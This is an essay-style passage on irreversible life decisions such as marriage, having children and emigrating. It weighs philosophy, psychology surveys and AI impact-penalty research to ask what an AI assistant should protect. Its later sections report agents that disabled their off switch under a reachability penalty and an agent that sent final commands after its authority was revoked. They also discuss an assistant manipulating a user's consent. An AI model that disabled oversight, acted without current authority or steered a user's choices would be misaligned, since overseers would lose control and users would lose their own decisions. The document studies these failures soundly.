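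If that is right, a commitment adds something to a life, and counting only the options it removes would miss this. But the commitment doesn't have to be irreversible, since a person can withdraw their will as well as give it. Chang considers whether this makes commitments too easy to leave and answers that the other person will usually have come to rely on the commitment. Someone who withdraws may still have to make amends, which can be very difficult. On this account, leaving is hard mostly because of what the commitment led the other person to expect.

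In *The (Dis)value of Commitment to One's Spouse*, Gheaus argues that commitment has no value of its own. She defines it as the intention to carry on even in circumstances where it would otherwise be rational to reconsider. Commitment closes off possible futures and makes a person less open to them, so she thinks it is worthwhile only as a means to something else. Love can also keep people together, and most of us would rather have a partner who stays out of love than one who stays because of a past decision. Gheaus therefore thinks it would be better if couples could achieve the same things without commitment, and she favours making temporary marriage legally available.

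Gheaus's main example is Maggie and Ralph, the lovers in the television series *The Thorn Birds*, who love each other all their lives without any commitment. But they don't share a home, raise children together or depend on each other for money, so neither has much to lose if the other leaves. Gheaus accepts that marriages in which couples do share these things usually need commitment to last. Her argument works best against the idea that a vow improves love itself. It is weaker in a case like Ana's, since she may be sure that Ben loves her now but still need some protection in case he stops.

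### The argument that the vow is either reckless or empty

Moller (2003), in *An Argument against Marriage*, raises another objection to the vow, which he calls the Bachelor's Argument. Most people would hate to be in a loveless marriage, and a person who marries for love can't be sure the love will last. Divorce rates above 40 per cent suggest that it often doesn't, and many divorced couples once felt as certain as couples marrying now. Someone who promises to stay for life therefore takes a substantial risk of being permanently tied to a person they don't love.

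The obvious reply is that they could divorce, and Moller suggests that a change of feeling might release someone from the vow. If a teacher promises to meet his students on Thursday and the university cancels the course, he no longer has to turn up, because an assumption behind the promise has failed. A spouse could likewise say they made the vow assuming the love would last. But then marrying is pointless, because the vow stops binding as soon as someone wants to leave, and the couple hardly need it while they still love each other. If the vow instead survives the end of love, marrying is imprudent.

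He considers the reply that a vow may help by leading a spouse to try harder in the doubtful periods between love and indifference. He answers that ordinary caution is enough, because relationships are easier to break than to mend. This seems hasty, because it treats the spouse's feelings as something she only has to discover. Healey points out that committed partners have reasons to protect the relationship before it is in trouble, for example by making time for each other or not encouraging an attraction to someone else. Acting on these reasons can affect whether the love lasts.

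*The Finite Promise of Infinite Love* (2025) offers a more unusual reply. It interprets "I love you forever" as a way of loving without conditions, not as a forecast or a promise to stay for a set time. On that reading, Moller's statistics don't undermine the words, but the words also give Ana nothing to rely on when she decides whether to pay for Ben's degree.

Moller admits that some people may reasonably accept the risk for the sake of a family and a secure companion. He illustrates the risk by imagining that the gods offer a choice of two doors, with a loved spouse behind one and an unloved spouse behind the other. He concedes that this game leaves out the years of happiness that often come before a marriage fails. Those years are a large part of what a couple would weigh.

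The argument also assumes that once love is gone, a vow either obliges the spouse to stay or does nothing. Healey's account allows for something in between. In his example, Jamie has the power to end her fifteen-year relationship with Fred by telling him it is over. When she does, some duties end at once, such as his duty to buy her a birthday present, but others continue for a while. If Jamie is hospitalized soon afterwards, Fred still has a special reason to visit her, though a weaker one than before. Both also have a new duty to help each other disentangle their lives, although someone who leaves an abusive partner has no such duty. A vow can therefore matter after love has ended by changing what the person who leaves owes.

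Healey adds that many people value a partner who could leave but stays. He would value his own relationship less if his partner stayed only because she believed she couldn't leave. The introduction of divorce may have made one kind of binding promise impossible, but it also meant that couples who stayed together were choosing to, and both partners kept reaffirming the relationship by not leaving.

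John Stuart Mill argued against fully irrevocable marriage. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he says that the law should usually let people judge their own interests, because they know their own circumstances best. He makes an exception for someone who tries to decide irrevocably what will be good for them in the distant future. He trusts people's judgement when it is based on experience, but not when they make it beforehand and can't revise it after experience has shown it to be wrong. He says this applies especially to marriage. In *On Liberty* (1859), he gives the extreme case of a person who sells himself into slavery and so uses his freedom to give up all further freedom.

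A defender of permanent vows can answer that two adults who knowingly choose permanence have exercised their autonomy, and that overriding their choice would be paternalistic. Healey accepts much of this but argues for allowing exit because staying voluntarily is valuable. The dispute is partly about how much authority a person has over their later self, which is harder to settle when the choice will change what they care about.

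Mill thought the philosopher Wilhelm von Humboldt's proposal that either spouse could end a marriage just by declaring the wish to was too simple. He argued that a person who encourages another to build a life around their promise takes on obligations to them, and to any children they have together. He believed these obligations should count heavily in a decision to leave, though they need not force an unwilling spouse to stay.

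### Whether people grow to like what they can't undo

The claim about contentment comes from laboratory psychology. Gilbert and Ebert (2002) think people are good at finding merits in what they have, but start doing so in earnest only when they can't change it. After a dull first date, people look for someone else, but they are more likely to notice the kindness of a dull spouse. They tested this idea in *Decisions and Revisions* with 64 Harvard students who had volunteered to learn black-and-white photography. Each student took twelve pictures of things that mattered to them, made prints of two, and had to give one print away.

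The experimenter told some students they could swap prints during the next few days and told the others their choice was final. Some of the students then predicted how much they would prefer the print they had kept. The others reported their actual preference by email a few days later, on a 17-point scale. After the researchers excluded nine students, 25 of these reports remained, 12 from students who could swap and 13 from students who couldn't.

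The students who couldn't swap grew fonder of their print, relative to the one they had given up, than the students who could. The difference remained about eleven days after the choice, when nobody could swap any longer, but it was then only marginally significant. The 30 students who made predictions expected that the chance to swap would make no difference.

The students in this experiment knew the rule before they chose, so those with a final choice might have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert ruled this out in a second experiment with 60 students and nine art posters. Each student ranked the posters, chose between their third and fourth favourites, and only then learned whether they could exchange their choice during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, the 14 students with a final choice ranked their poster about 0.7 places higher on average than before, while the 15 who could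 exchange it had hardly changed their ranking. Another 31 students again predicted no difference. When the researchers described the poster study to 89 other people, about 66 per cent said they would rather be in the group that could exchange posters.

The second experiment is a useful check on the first, but both are small, and both main results only just reached statistical significance. The researchers also left out the only student who swapped her print. That made sense for a study of how people feel about something they keep, but it means the results don't cover people who undo a bad choice, who gain the most from being able to swap.

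In *Keeping Doors Open*, Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely (2004) studied how much people will pay to keep their options. Participants earned money in a computer game by clicking inside rooms behind three doors. In one version, doors shrank and eventually vanished if players neglected them. Players gave up earnings to keep these doors open, even when they had little interest in what was behind them. They still did this when they had more practice or information about the payoffs. Shin and Ariely attributed this more to a dislike of losing things than to a wish for flexibility.

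If people reacted the same way outside the laboratory, many would accept an assistant's offer of a reversible version of every choice, and some would be less content as a result. A user's preference for keeping an option would then be weak evidence that the option was worth keeping. But the players lost little when a door vanished, and a student could be happy with either of two prints, whereas a person who can't leave a bad marriage may lose a great deal.

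Marriage also differs from choosing a print in ways that matter to the result, because a spouse's behavior after the choice keeps giving new reasons to stay or go. Overlooking a photograph's flaws may be harmless, but a wife who learns to overlook her husband's violence has become more content without becoming better off. The fall in domestic violence also suggests that people treat their spouses better when those spouses can leave. Gilbert and Ebert themselves say that being able to change one's mind might well increase satisfaction for someone forced to choose a marriage partner without knowing much about them.

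They also mention the psychologist David Myers, who suggested that married Americans may have become less satisfied because marriage had become changeable. Easier divorce should have raised average satisfaction by removing the unhappiest couples, yet satisfaction fell for 25 years. Too much else about marriage changed in those years for the trend to show that changeability was the cause. The experiments support the modest conclusion that people can underestimate how well they will adapt to a choice between things they already like. They provide little evidence about whether permanence makes married people happier.

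### Finality, or a cost high enough to rely on

Most married people can legally divorce, though doing so usually takes money and time and causes distress. People might value marriage for being hard to leave rather than impossible to leave, because the difficulty lets each spouse count on the other not to leave lightly.

Research on home ownership supports this second reading. *Collateralized Marriage* (Lafortune and Low, 2023) argues that a shared house can work like the security on a loan. US law divides a couple's joint property when they divorce, and a house is hard to hide or sell quickly, so a spouse who gives up earnings to look after children has some financial protection if the marriage ends. Lafortune and Low compared Americans who faced high and low house prices at 25, the most common age to marry. Those who had faced higher prices were less likely to own homes, and in later years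 the women worked more and the men less. There were also signs that they had fewer children and divorced more. The effect on work did not appear among renters or childless couples.

Couples seem to invest more in each other when they have some security, even though either can still leave. But this security costs money. Lafortune and Low found that a person's wealth became a much stronger predictor of whether they married once the law allowed unilateral divorce and treated married and unmarried parents more alike. Their evidence comes only from the United States, where the law and the welfare system may make a house matter more than it would elsewhere.

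There is still a case for irreversibility itself. Ben might become so successful that he wouldn't notice the 7-point penalty for leaving. A penalty also invites the spouses to weigh it against the benefits of leaving, and refusing to make that comparison is much of what Gheaus means by commitment. For couples whose traditions don't recognize divorce, a marriage they can leave may be less valuable, however large the penalty. Healey grants that being able to leave may rule out one valuable kind of commitment while making another possible.

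But a couple can treat their marriage as permanent even where divorce is easy, by refusing to consider leaving. The law can add protection in case one of them later changes their mind, and the example of Ana and Ben suggests that a payment can provide much of this protection. So for most marriages, a reliable cost of leaving explains more of what people value than irreversibility does, provided the cost doesn't trap someone who is in danger.

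Without discounting, the reachability penalty for a wedding is the same whether a divorce would take an afternoon or ten years, and regardless of which spouse would have to pay for it.

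## When waiting helps and when it does not: having children and emigrating

A couple can value a binding choice and still do better by making it later. The best reason for an assistant to advise them to wait is probably the argument about the redwood forest, which Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry published separately in 1974. A small example shows how much people have to learn while waiting for the wait to be worthwhile.

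### What a delay has to buy

Suppose an act is worth 10 points per period to someone if it suits them and −6 if it doesn't. The two cases are equally likely, there are two periods, and nobody can undo the act.

| What the person does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts now | ½ × 20 − ½ × 12 | 4 |
| Waits one period, learns which case they are in, and acts only if it is the good one | ½ × 10 | 5 |
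| Waits one period, learns nothing, and acts anyway | ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 | 2 |
| Waits to learn, but has a 40 per cent chance of losing the opportunity | 0.6 × 5 | 3 |

Waiting and learning is worth 1 point more than acting now. Economists call this gain quasi-option value, the amount by which waiting beats the better of the two decisions a person could make today. If they learn nothing while waiting, they lose a period and gain nothing.

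In this example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the chance of losing the opportunity exceeds one in five. Its value also depends on how reliable the information is. If the person's source is right with probability r, and the person acts only when it is favourable, waiting is worth 8r − 3. That exceeds 4 only if the source is right more than seven times in eight.

An example with only two periods makes waiting look worse than it often is. Over ten periods, acting now is worth 20 points and waiting one period to learn the truth is worth 45, because a mistake lasts much longer. Waiting is then better than acting now if the source of information is right more than about 65 per cent of the time. So for a choice that lasts decades, it can be well worth waiting a year for fairly modest information. Waiting a year and learning nothing is still worse than acting now, because it is worth 18 points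 rather than 20.

There are few estimates of how much this matters in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes some of them. In a study of forests in Costa Rica, uncertainty justified more conservation, but the result depended much more on how much the forests were worth. In a survey, 158 people living near a lake in Iowa put a high price on the chance to learn. To improve the lake's water now instead of waiting a year to learn more, they in effect demanded a discount of more than three quarters of what they would otherwise have paid.

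### What nobody can learn beforehand

Having a child looks like an obvious case for caution, since it is irreversible and its results are uncertain. But L. A. Paul denies that a prospective parent can learn the most important thing about it by waiting. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, set out Paul's argument as follows:

1. Before having a child, a person cannot know how good or bad the experience of being a parent would be for them.
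2. That experience is the central consideration in the decision.
3. If both of these are true, the person cannot rank having a child against not having one.
4. A decision between options that a person cannot rank cannot be rational.

A thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a room without colours, supports the first step. However much she reads about red, she learns what it is like to see it only when she leaves. Paul thinks that becoming a parent is similar, and that it also changes what a person cares about. Even a prospective parent who could foresee the experience would have to decide whether to judge it by their present values or their later ones.

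In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) applies this conclusion equally to people who stay childless because of how they imagine parenthood, so it is not a reason to avoid having children. A choice that "cannot be rational" is one that the usual theory of rational choice can't settle, and it need not be foolish. Paul suggests that people ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life, and the new self, would be like.

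Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) had already described much of the problem in discussing "opting", her word for knowingly making a life-changing, irreversible decision. She compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* uses food shopping to illustrate medium and small decisions. Planning the week's groceries is a medium decision, which one can make by weighing pros and cons. Picking one of several identical boxes of cornflakes is a small one, with nothing to weigh. A big decision changes the beliefs and desires a person would use to weigh it.

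People's lives can also change through converting or drifting, neither of which involves opting. Someone who converts comes to have a new outlook without quite choosing it. Religious conversion is the standard case, but love or ambition can have the same effect, and people have converted both to and from communism. Drifting means taking a series of ordinary steps without ever facing the larger decision, and seeing only afterwards where they led.

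The danger in advising people to wait is that they may drift. If an assistant suggests every year that a couple wait until the next to decide whether to have children, each delay is small and seems harmless, but the couple may end up childless without having decided to be.

If Paul is right, such advice also loses one of its main supposed benefits. In the two-period example, waiting was worth 5 points only because the person found out whether the act would suit them. If only parents can find that out, a couple who wait are in the third row of the table, where waiting is worth half as much as acting now. They may still learn other useful things, such as whether their relationship is sound or whether they can afford a bigger flat. An assistant that knows of something like this has a reason to mention it, but if it recommends delay simply because the step is irreversible, it is relying on a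 gain that may not exist.

In a footnote, Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they had them. Eventually he had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. The outcome scored −6 by his earlier standards and 10 by his later ones. He had foreseen the change accurately, so more information would not have helped him decide which standards to use.

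### Replies to Paul

Many philosophers think that Paul has overstated the problem. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that a person can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. People do this whenever they order an unfamiliar dish on a friend's recommendation. A prospective parent can ask other parents and look at surveys, especially of people who resemble them. Paul answers that a particular person can't predict their own response from data about large groups, and that parents' experiences vary widely. Both points are also true of most medical treatments, which patients can still choose rationally. The calculation in the table needs only a probability, so the person doesn't have to know the outcome.

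Reuter and Messerli dispute the second step, that the experience is the central consideration. In their example, a woman gives 40 per cent of the weight to whether her partner wants a child, 35 per cent to whether they can afford one, and 25 per cent to what having one would be like. Her partner is strongly in favour and their finances are neutral. On those two criteria, having a child scores 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175. Even if the experience counted entirely against having a child, not having one would score only 0.425. She can therefore rank the options without knowing what parenthood is like. The unknown criterion can change the ranking only if its weight is greater than one option's lead on the other criteria.

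Their surveys suggest that many people do choose this way, treating the experience as one consideration among several and often a minor one. This is a good answer to Paul's claim about how people usually decide, but it helps less with the change in values, because the woman may weigh her partner's wishes, her money and her own experience quite differently once she is a mother.

Richard Pettigrew addresses that problem in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group who disagree, and scores each possible life by a weighted average of how much those selves value it. Suppose a woman now gives 7 points to a childless life and 4 to life as a parent. If she stays childless, her values won't change. If she has a child, she will come to give parenthood 9. If her future self gets a weight of w and her present self gets the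 rest, life as a parent scores 4 + 5w, and the childless life scores 7 whatever the weight. By this method, she should have the child if w is above 0.6.

Her past selves can have some weight too, for instance if she spent years preparing for a life she is now thinking of giving up. Pettigrew leaves people a good deal of freedom in choosing the weights, which seems right for a person deciding about her own life. But an AI would oppose having the child if w were set at 0.5 and favour it if w were set at 0.7, so a designer can't treat that number as a technical detail.

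Another reply is that people often don't make these choices by forecasting. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard uses the term "practical identity" for a description under which a person values themselves, such as being a teacher or a member of a faith. Someone may have a child because being a parent is part of how they see themselves, much as a doctor may treat patients without first estimating how much she will enjoy treating them. This avoids Paul's argument, since the reason doesn't depend on what the experience is like. But it doesn't help people who have no settled view of themselves as parents or non-parents, who are probably the most likely to ask for advice.

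In *What Imagination Teaches* (2020), Amy Kind argues that imagination can teach us more than Paul allows. Someone who has nursed a sick relative and looked after a younger brother can combine and adjust those memories to imagine, reasonably closely, an experience they haven't had. If so, a couple who wait could learn something by, for example, taking care of friends' children, but a few weekends may teach them most of what they can learn this way. So neither view gives much support to a long delay. If Paul is right, waiting can't teach the couple what parenthood would be like for them, and if Kind is right, they may already have a fair idea or be able to get one quickly.

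### What parents say afterwards

Anyone who wants to rely on other people's experience of having children can look to surveys of parents. Ivanski (2026), in *I love my children but, if I could go back in time*, asked Canadian parents whether they would choose to become parents again. Piotrowski (2021), in *How many parents regret having children*, asked a representative sample of younger Polish parents a similar question and described earlier surveys in the United States and Germany. The polling company YouGov asked British parents about regret in two ways.

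| Country and source | Parents asked | What counted as regret | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Gallup | Over 45 | Would have no children if they could do it again | 7% |
| Germany, 2016 survey | Adults | Agreed that they would not want children if choosing again | 8% fully, 11% "rather" |
| Poland, Piotrowski | 1,175 people aged 18–40 | Would choose a life without children | 13.6% |
| Canada, Ivanski | 462 people recruited online | Would not choose to become a parent again | 10.2% |
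| Britain, YouGov | Parents | Regret having children | 8% |
| Britain, YouGov | Parents, in a separate survey | Would have no children if they could do it again | 4% |

The figures vary with the country, the question and the parents' circumstances. In Britain, twice as many parents said they regretted having children as said they would have none if they could start again, and most of those with regrets described the regrets as small. The German figure is 8 per cent, or 19 per cent if it includes people who only "rather" agreed. In Poland, 27.3 per cent of single parents said they would have chosen a life without children, compared with 9.8 per cent of married parents.

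Regret is far from negligible, but it is much less common than the even odds in the two-period example. With a 10 per cent chance of the bad outcome, acting now is worth 16.8 points, and waiting a period for perfect information is worth only 9. But these surveys cover people who became parents, most of whom probably wanted to, so someone who is seriously unsure may run a higher risk. Ivanski found that parents who remembered not wanting children had more regrets (a correlation of 0.33). Having had little idea of parenthood or experience of childcare was more weakly correlated with regret (0.16). Most of the Canadian parents agreed that they hadn't known what parenting was like, which supports Paul's first step, yet about nine in ten would do it again.

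If these correlations are a guide, an assistant would learn more by asking someone whether they want a child than by testing how much they know about having one. The evidence is fairly weak because the parents were recalling how they had felt years before, and people who regret having children may remember wanting them less than they did.

A deeper problem with using regret as a test is that parents answer with the values they acquired by becoming parents. A low rate of regret therefore can't show whether parenthood was good for them or merely changed their standards. The boring father, for example, would have told YouGov that he had no regrets. Some people may also adapt because they can't reverse the choice, as the photography students did with their prints, and others may not admit to a regret that could hurt their children.

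The surveys also show that some people regret having too few children, a regret that an irreversibility penalty does not take into account. In Britain, 29 per cent of parents told YouGov that they would have had more children, while 4 per cent would have had fewer and 4 per cent would have had none. *To Have Kids or Not*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports a 2021 survey of 1,518 American adults in which more than a third wished they had more children. These figures may exaggerate how many people made a mistake, because it is easier to wish for another child than to raise one. But they do not support the idea that people mostly err by having children when they should have waited.

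### Emigration can be tried first

Reuter and Messerli count moving to a different part of the world among transformative decisions, but an emigrant can learn by a method that a prospective parent can't use. She can go and see. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, and a person who finds that the move doesn't suit them can return after one period at a cost of 1. Going now is then worth

½ × 20 − ½ × (6 + 1) = 6.5

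This is better than both emigrating permanently (4) and waiting to learn (5). If returning subtracts c points, the trial is worth 7 − c/2, which is still better than waiting as long as c is less than 4. Making the move easier to undo gives people a reason to do it sooner. An assistant that responds to uncertainty by advising delay would give bad advice here, even to a user who only wanted to avoid a lasting mistake.

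Michael Burda, in *Migration and the Option Value of Waiting* (1995), used the value of waiting to explain why fewer people moved from eastern to western Germany after reunification than the wage gap would suggest. If eastern wages might soon catch up, it made sense to wait and see. Paul O'Connell, in *Migration under Uncertainty* (1997), distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. People who are unsure how conditions will change have a reason to wait, but those who are unsure what a place is like now, and can find out only by living there, have a reason to go.

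Unlike having a child, moving abroad is often temporary. According to the *International Migration Outlook* for 2008, between 20 and 50 per cent of immigrants to the rich countries it examined left within five years, depending on the country and the period. These figures don't show how many people regretted moving, since some went on to a third country and many students and workers on fixed contracts had always meant to leave.

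Even someone who can return to the same town may feel like a stranger there, as the young Poles in Waniek's interviews discovered. The trial itself may change them. After a year abroad, a person deciding whether to go home has new friends, new habits and perhaps a new idea of what a good life involves, so the −6 or 10 no longer reflects the judgment of the person who left. A visit of a few weeks avoids most of this change, but the person also learns less, because visitors rarely live through a winter, file a tax return or have a dispute with a landlord.

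The emigrant with the residence permit could make her departure more like a trial by keeping the permit for a while. In the European Union, for example, people with long-term resident status generally lose it only after 12 consecutive months outside the Union. Giving notice on the flat and resigning from the job make it harder to come back, and surrendering the permit may make it impossible. If coming back would lose her 6 points, the trial is worth no more than leaving for good.

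Keeping the option to return can make emigration less successful. Christian Dustmann's *Temporary Migration, Human Capital, and Language Fluency of Migrants* (1999) found that immigrants in Germany who expected to stay longer tended to speak better German. People who intend to stay may differ in other ways, but someone who may leave next year plausibly puts less effort into learning the language and making friends. An emigrant who wants to make returning impossible may have noticed this tendency in herself. If keeping the option to return lowered the good outcome from 10 points per period to 7.5, the trial would again be worth only 4.

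### Waiting also closes options

The forest in the economists' example will still be there next year, so waiting costs only the income lost in the meantime. The OECD points out that climate policy is different, because acting and delaying can both cause irreversible losses. A government that delays avoids committing money it can't recover, but it may let irreversible warming continue. Many life choices are more like climate policy than like the forest.

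Fertility is the clearest case where waiting can close off an option. Dik Habbema and colleagues, in *Realizing a Desired Family Size* (2015), used a computer simulation to estimate when couples should start trying. Without IVF, a couple have a 90 per cent chance of at least one child if they start when the woman is 32, 75 per cent if she is 37, and 50 per cent if she is 41. So about one in six couples who would have had a child by starting at 32 would not have one if they waited until 37, and a third of the rest would not if they waited until 41. A couple who want a 90 per cent chance of two children need to start by the time the woman is 27. These are averages from a model, and a particular couple's chances may be much better or worse. But a 37-year-old who follows advice to keep her options open and waits four years takes a substantial risk of losing the chance to have a child.

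Emigrants have deadlines too. Many countries offer working-holiday visas that let young people try living abroad without committing to stay, but the age limit is usually 30 or 35. Someone who wins a place in the American green card lottery must obtain the visa by the end of the fiscal year the lottery covers or lose the place, and job offers expire even sooner.

An irreversibility penalty can treat these losses very differently from the ones people choose. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty in the two-state model of parenthood is the same for becoming infertile while childless as for having a child. But an assistant with an inaction baseline incurs no penalty for doing nothing while a couple's fertility declines or a visa deadline passes.

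A deadline is not in itself a reason to act. Rutgers' *Family Planning and the Fear of Missing Out* reports a study that found that fear of missing out was a leading motive among parents who later regretted having children. An assistant that kept reminding people of their age could push some of them into having children and regretting it. In the table, the chance of losing the opportunity made waiting less attractive without making the act itself better. If the odds of a bad outcome were high enough, the right choice would be to let the opportunity go.

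### People who let a coin decide

Ullmann-Margalit quotes a short poem by Piet Hein that advises undecided people to toss a coin, because while it is in the air they will notice which result they are hoping for. The economist Steven Levitt persuaded thousands of people to go further and obey the coin. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a website where undecided people chose a question, such as whether to quit their job, and tossed a virtual coin that told them whether to make the change. Levitt collected 22,511 usable tosses and surveyed people again after two months and six months.

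For the questions that outside raters considered important, people who got heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change, and six months later they were happier on average. Since chance decided who got heads, the two groups should have been alike at the start. Levitt assumed that the coin could affect happiness only through the decision, so he attributed the whole difference to the people whose decisions the coin changed. On that assumption, making an important change raised their happiness by about 2.2 points, with a standard error of 0.65. The paper describes the scale as having seven points in one place and ten in another, but the average answer was close to 7, which makes sense only on a ten-point scale.

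If people chose well, those who were undecided should have been about equally happy either way. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. This gives designers a reason to doubt that the status quo is a safe default when a user is torn. At two months, only half of the people assigned by coin toss to make a change had done so, while three quarters of those assigned not to change had kept things as they were.

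The size of the effect is hard to believe, however. Heads raised the share of people who quit their jobs by only 7 percentage points. Dividing a small difference in average happiness by that small number gives an estimated gain of 5.2 points for quitting. The standard error was 2.3, so the true gain could be far smaller. The coin might also have affected people in other ways. For instance, those who got tails might have kept worrying about a job they had hoped to be told to leave. Most participants found the study through media connected with Levitt's *Freakonomics* books, and tended to be young, male and highly educated. Many never answered the later surveys. Levitt compared the answers with reports from friends and relatives and found no strong sign that this had distorted the effect on happiness, but those reports covered only some of the participants.

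Quitting a job and breaking up with a partner were the only important decisions that showed a statistically significant gain in happiness at six months. Both end a commitment, and people can often find another job or partner afterwards, so this is evidence that people stay too long in commitments they could leave. It provides very little evidence about taking on commitments they couldn't leave. The estimate for proposing marriage was too imprecise to use, because only 220 people tossed a coin about it. The coin toss had almost no influence on whether people moved house in the first two months, let alone emigrated.

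It did influence decisions about having a child, by about 19 percentage points. The estimated effect on happiness at six months was slightly negative and well within the margin of error. Six months is shorter than a pregnancy, so hardly any of these people could have had the child by then.

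## What to protect instead of reversibility, tested on the same cases

A designer who doubts that an AI should protect reversibility has to say what it should protect instead. The main candidates are people's options, their authorisation, their power to correct the AI, and the particular things they care about. Each is easier to compare with reversibility if it is stated as a rule that a single action can break.

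- **Reachability:** people can still reach every state that they could have reached had the AI done nothing.
- **Options:** the person can still attain about as many goals as if the AI had done nothing, with every goal counting the same.
- **Authorisation:** the AI takes no irreversible step in a person's life unless that person has decided, voluntarily and with the relevant information, that it should happen.
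- **Correctability:** people can stop the AI or change its behaviour as easily after the action as before it.
- **Weighted losses:** the AI multiplies each loss it causes by how much, on the evidence it has, the people affected care about it. It holds back if the total passes a limit.

In each of the six test cases, an AI carries out the last step. Two adults who want to marry ask an assistant to file the papers. A woman whose family has threatened her, and who would not dare to seek a divorce, asks it to file her marriage papers. A couple who have talked about having a child for three years ask it to book fertility treatment, which succeeds. A man renewing his passport clicks the wrong button, and the assistant submits a form renouncing his citizenship, which his country will not restore. An assistant spends months persuading a woman to emigrate, then surrenders her residence permit at her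 request. A household robot tidying a cupboard throws out a chipped cup that belonged to the owner's grandmother.

Most people would probably want the AI to help with the free marriage and the child, and to hold back in the other four cases.

| Case | Reachability | Options | Authorisation | Correctability | Weighted losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free marriage | Objects | Depends on the list of goals | Allows | Allows | Allows |
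| Coerced marriage | Objects | Objects | Objects | Allows | Objects if the AI knows her wishes |
| Planned child | Objects | Depends on the list of goals | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Citizenship renounced by mistake | Objects | Objects | Objects | Allows | Objects |
| Emigration the AI talked someone into | Objects | Depends on the new country | Objects if the AI misled her | Allows | Allows if the AI learned her wishes afterwards |
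| Heirloom thrown out | Objects | Allows | Objects | Allows | Objects if the AI knows what the cup means |

### Why the verdicts differ

Reachability matches most people's judgment in four of the six cases, but only because it penalises everything. It also treats the free and the coerced marriage alike. A better formula wouldn't change that, because the two weddings can start and end in the same states, and a measure based only on states can't tell them apart. A designer could add "she agreed freely" to the description of each state, but then the measure would depend on authorisation.

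Counting options does a little better. It separates the two weddings because it measures what a person can really do, and the woman who didn't marry freely can't safely leave. Its verdict on the free wedding depends on what the designer counts. Marriage lowered a person's power when the goals were the three marital states, but left it unchanged when the goals were whole courses of life that included a possible divorce. The emigration passes if the new country offers more opportunities than the old one, regardless of how the assistant got the woman to go.

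Losing the cup adds very little to the penalty, because the cup matters to only one or two goals out of thousands. Krakovna and colleagues noticed a related problem with penalizing lost empowerment. If an AI makes one state unreachable and another reachable, the person's empowerment may not change. A robot that replaced the grandmother's cup with a new one could therefore escape the penalty.

Correctability allows all six actions, since the owner can still switch off the robot after it has thrown out the cup. A designer still needs correctability, whatever else the AI protects, because it guards against an AI that nobody can stop. Protecting reachability doesn't guarantee correctability. Some agents with a penalty on lost reachability disabled their off switch when the baseline was inaction. When the baseline was the starting state, agents didn't disable the switch under any of the penalties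 that Krakovna and colleagues tried, probably because disabling it was itself irreversible.

Weighting the losses gives good verdicts when the AI knows what people care about. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tried to learn this without asking anyone. They reasoned that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a vase is unbroken in a room where someone has been walking, that person has probably been avoiding it. Their method simulates how the person would have behaved given different things they might have wanted, and favours the wishes that best explain the room as the robot finds it.

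In one test, a toy train needed a new battery every ten steps, and the supply could not be replenished. The robot's stated task was only to stand by a door. Relative reachability counted using up a battery as a side effect, so the robot let the train stop. The robot that learned from its surroundings saw that a battery was missing and the train was running, inferred that the person wanted it to run, and put in another battery. This robot did worse when a vase stood far from any route the person would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that the person cared about it, and the robot walked through it, while robots with either of the two penalties on change went around it. A cup at the back of a cupboard is similar, because its being intact is little evidence that anyone cares about it.

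The method is also biased towards the life a person already has. The emigrant's furnished flat and regular visits to her father suggest that she values them, and nothing in the flat shows that she has decided to leave. Krakovna and colleagues expect the method to cause interference because it uses the starting state as its baseline.

In the persuasion case, the assistant may have changed the weights themselves. If it has spent months convincing the woman that her permit is worthless, it will find that she cares little about losing the permit. To correct for this, it would have to use her wishes from before the conversations, which would be wrong for someone who had changed her mind for good reasons.

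### What counts as authorisation

Authorisation gives the expected verdict in five cases. In the sixth, the verdict depends on how the assistant changed the woman's mind, which seems right. Authorisation also avoids a basic fault of the penalties, which count a wedding only as a loss. The couple's decision to marry removes the objection, so the AI doesn't have to estimate how much being married is worth to them.

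However, an assistant can't observe authorisation directly. It can observe a click, a signature or a typed "yes", and the person gave one of these in the coerced marriage, the mistaken renunciation and the emigration. An assistant that checked only for a yes would therefore get three of the six cases wrong if it had misled the emigrant, while the reachability penalty gets two wrong. Recorded consent is also a proxy, and a designer who adopts it carelessly may do worse than one who keeps the penalty.

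*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a safeguard for customer-service software agents that helps define what a person's consent should cover. It treats missing information and missing permission as separate problems. A customer who explains why she might cancel a booking has given a reason but has not authorised the cancellation. The software then shows her the exact action and any consequences that need her approval. Her confirmation covers that action once, and she has to confirm again if the action or its consequences change. A man about to renounce his citizenship by mistake would have a fair chance of noticing if such a screen showed him the words "renounce citizenship".

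The decision must also still stand when the AI acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports tests in which an agent's authority changed partway through a task. One model, Qwen, completed 15 tasks without authority. In 12 of them, it had sent the final command together with the preparatory steps, before any notice of the change could arrive. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found mechanisms for granting and checking permission but almost none for withdrawing it or letting it expire. If an emigrant gave her instructions in March and began to have doubts in May, she could still lose her permit in June because nobody had told the assistant to ask her again.

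Finally, people can authorise only changes that are theirs to decide. The emigrant can give up her own permit but not her husband's, and both partners must decide to marry.

### Consent that the AI has shaped

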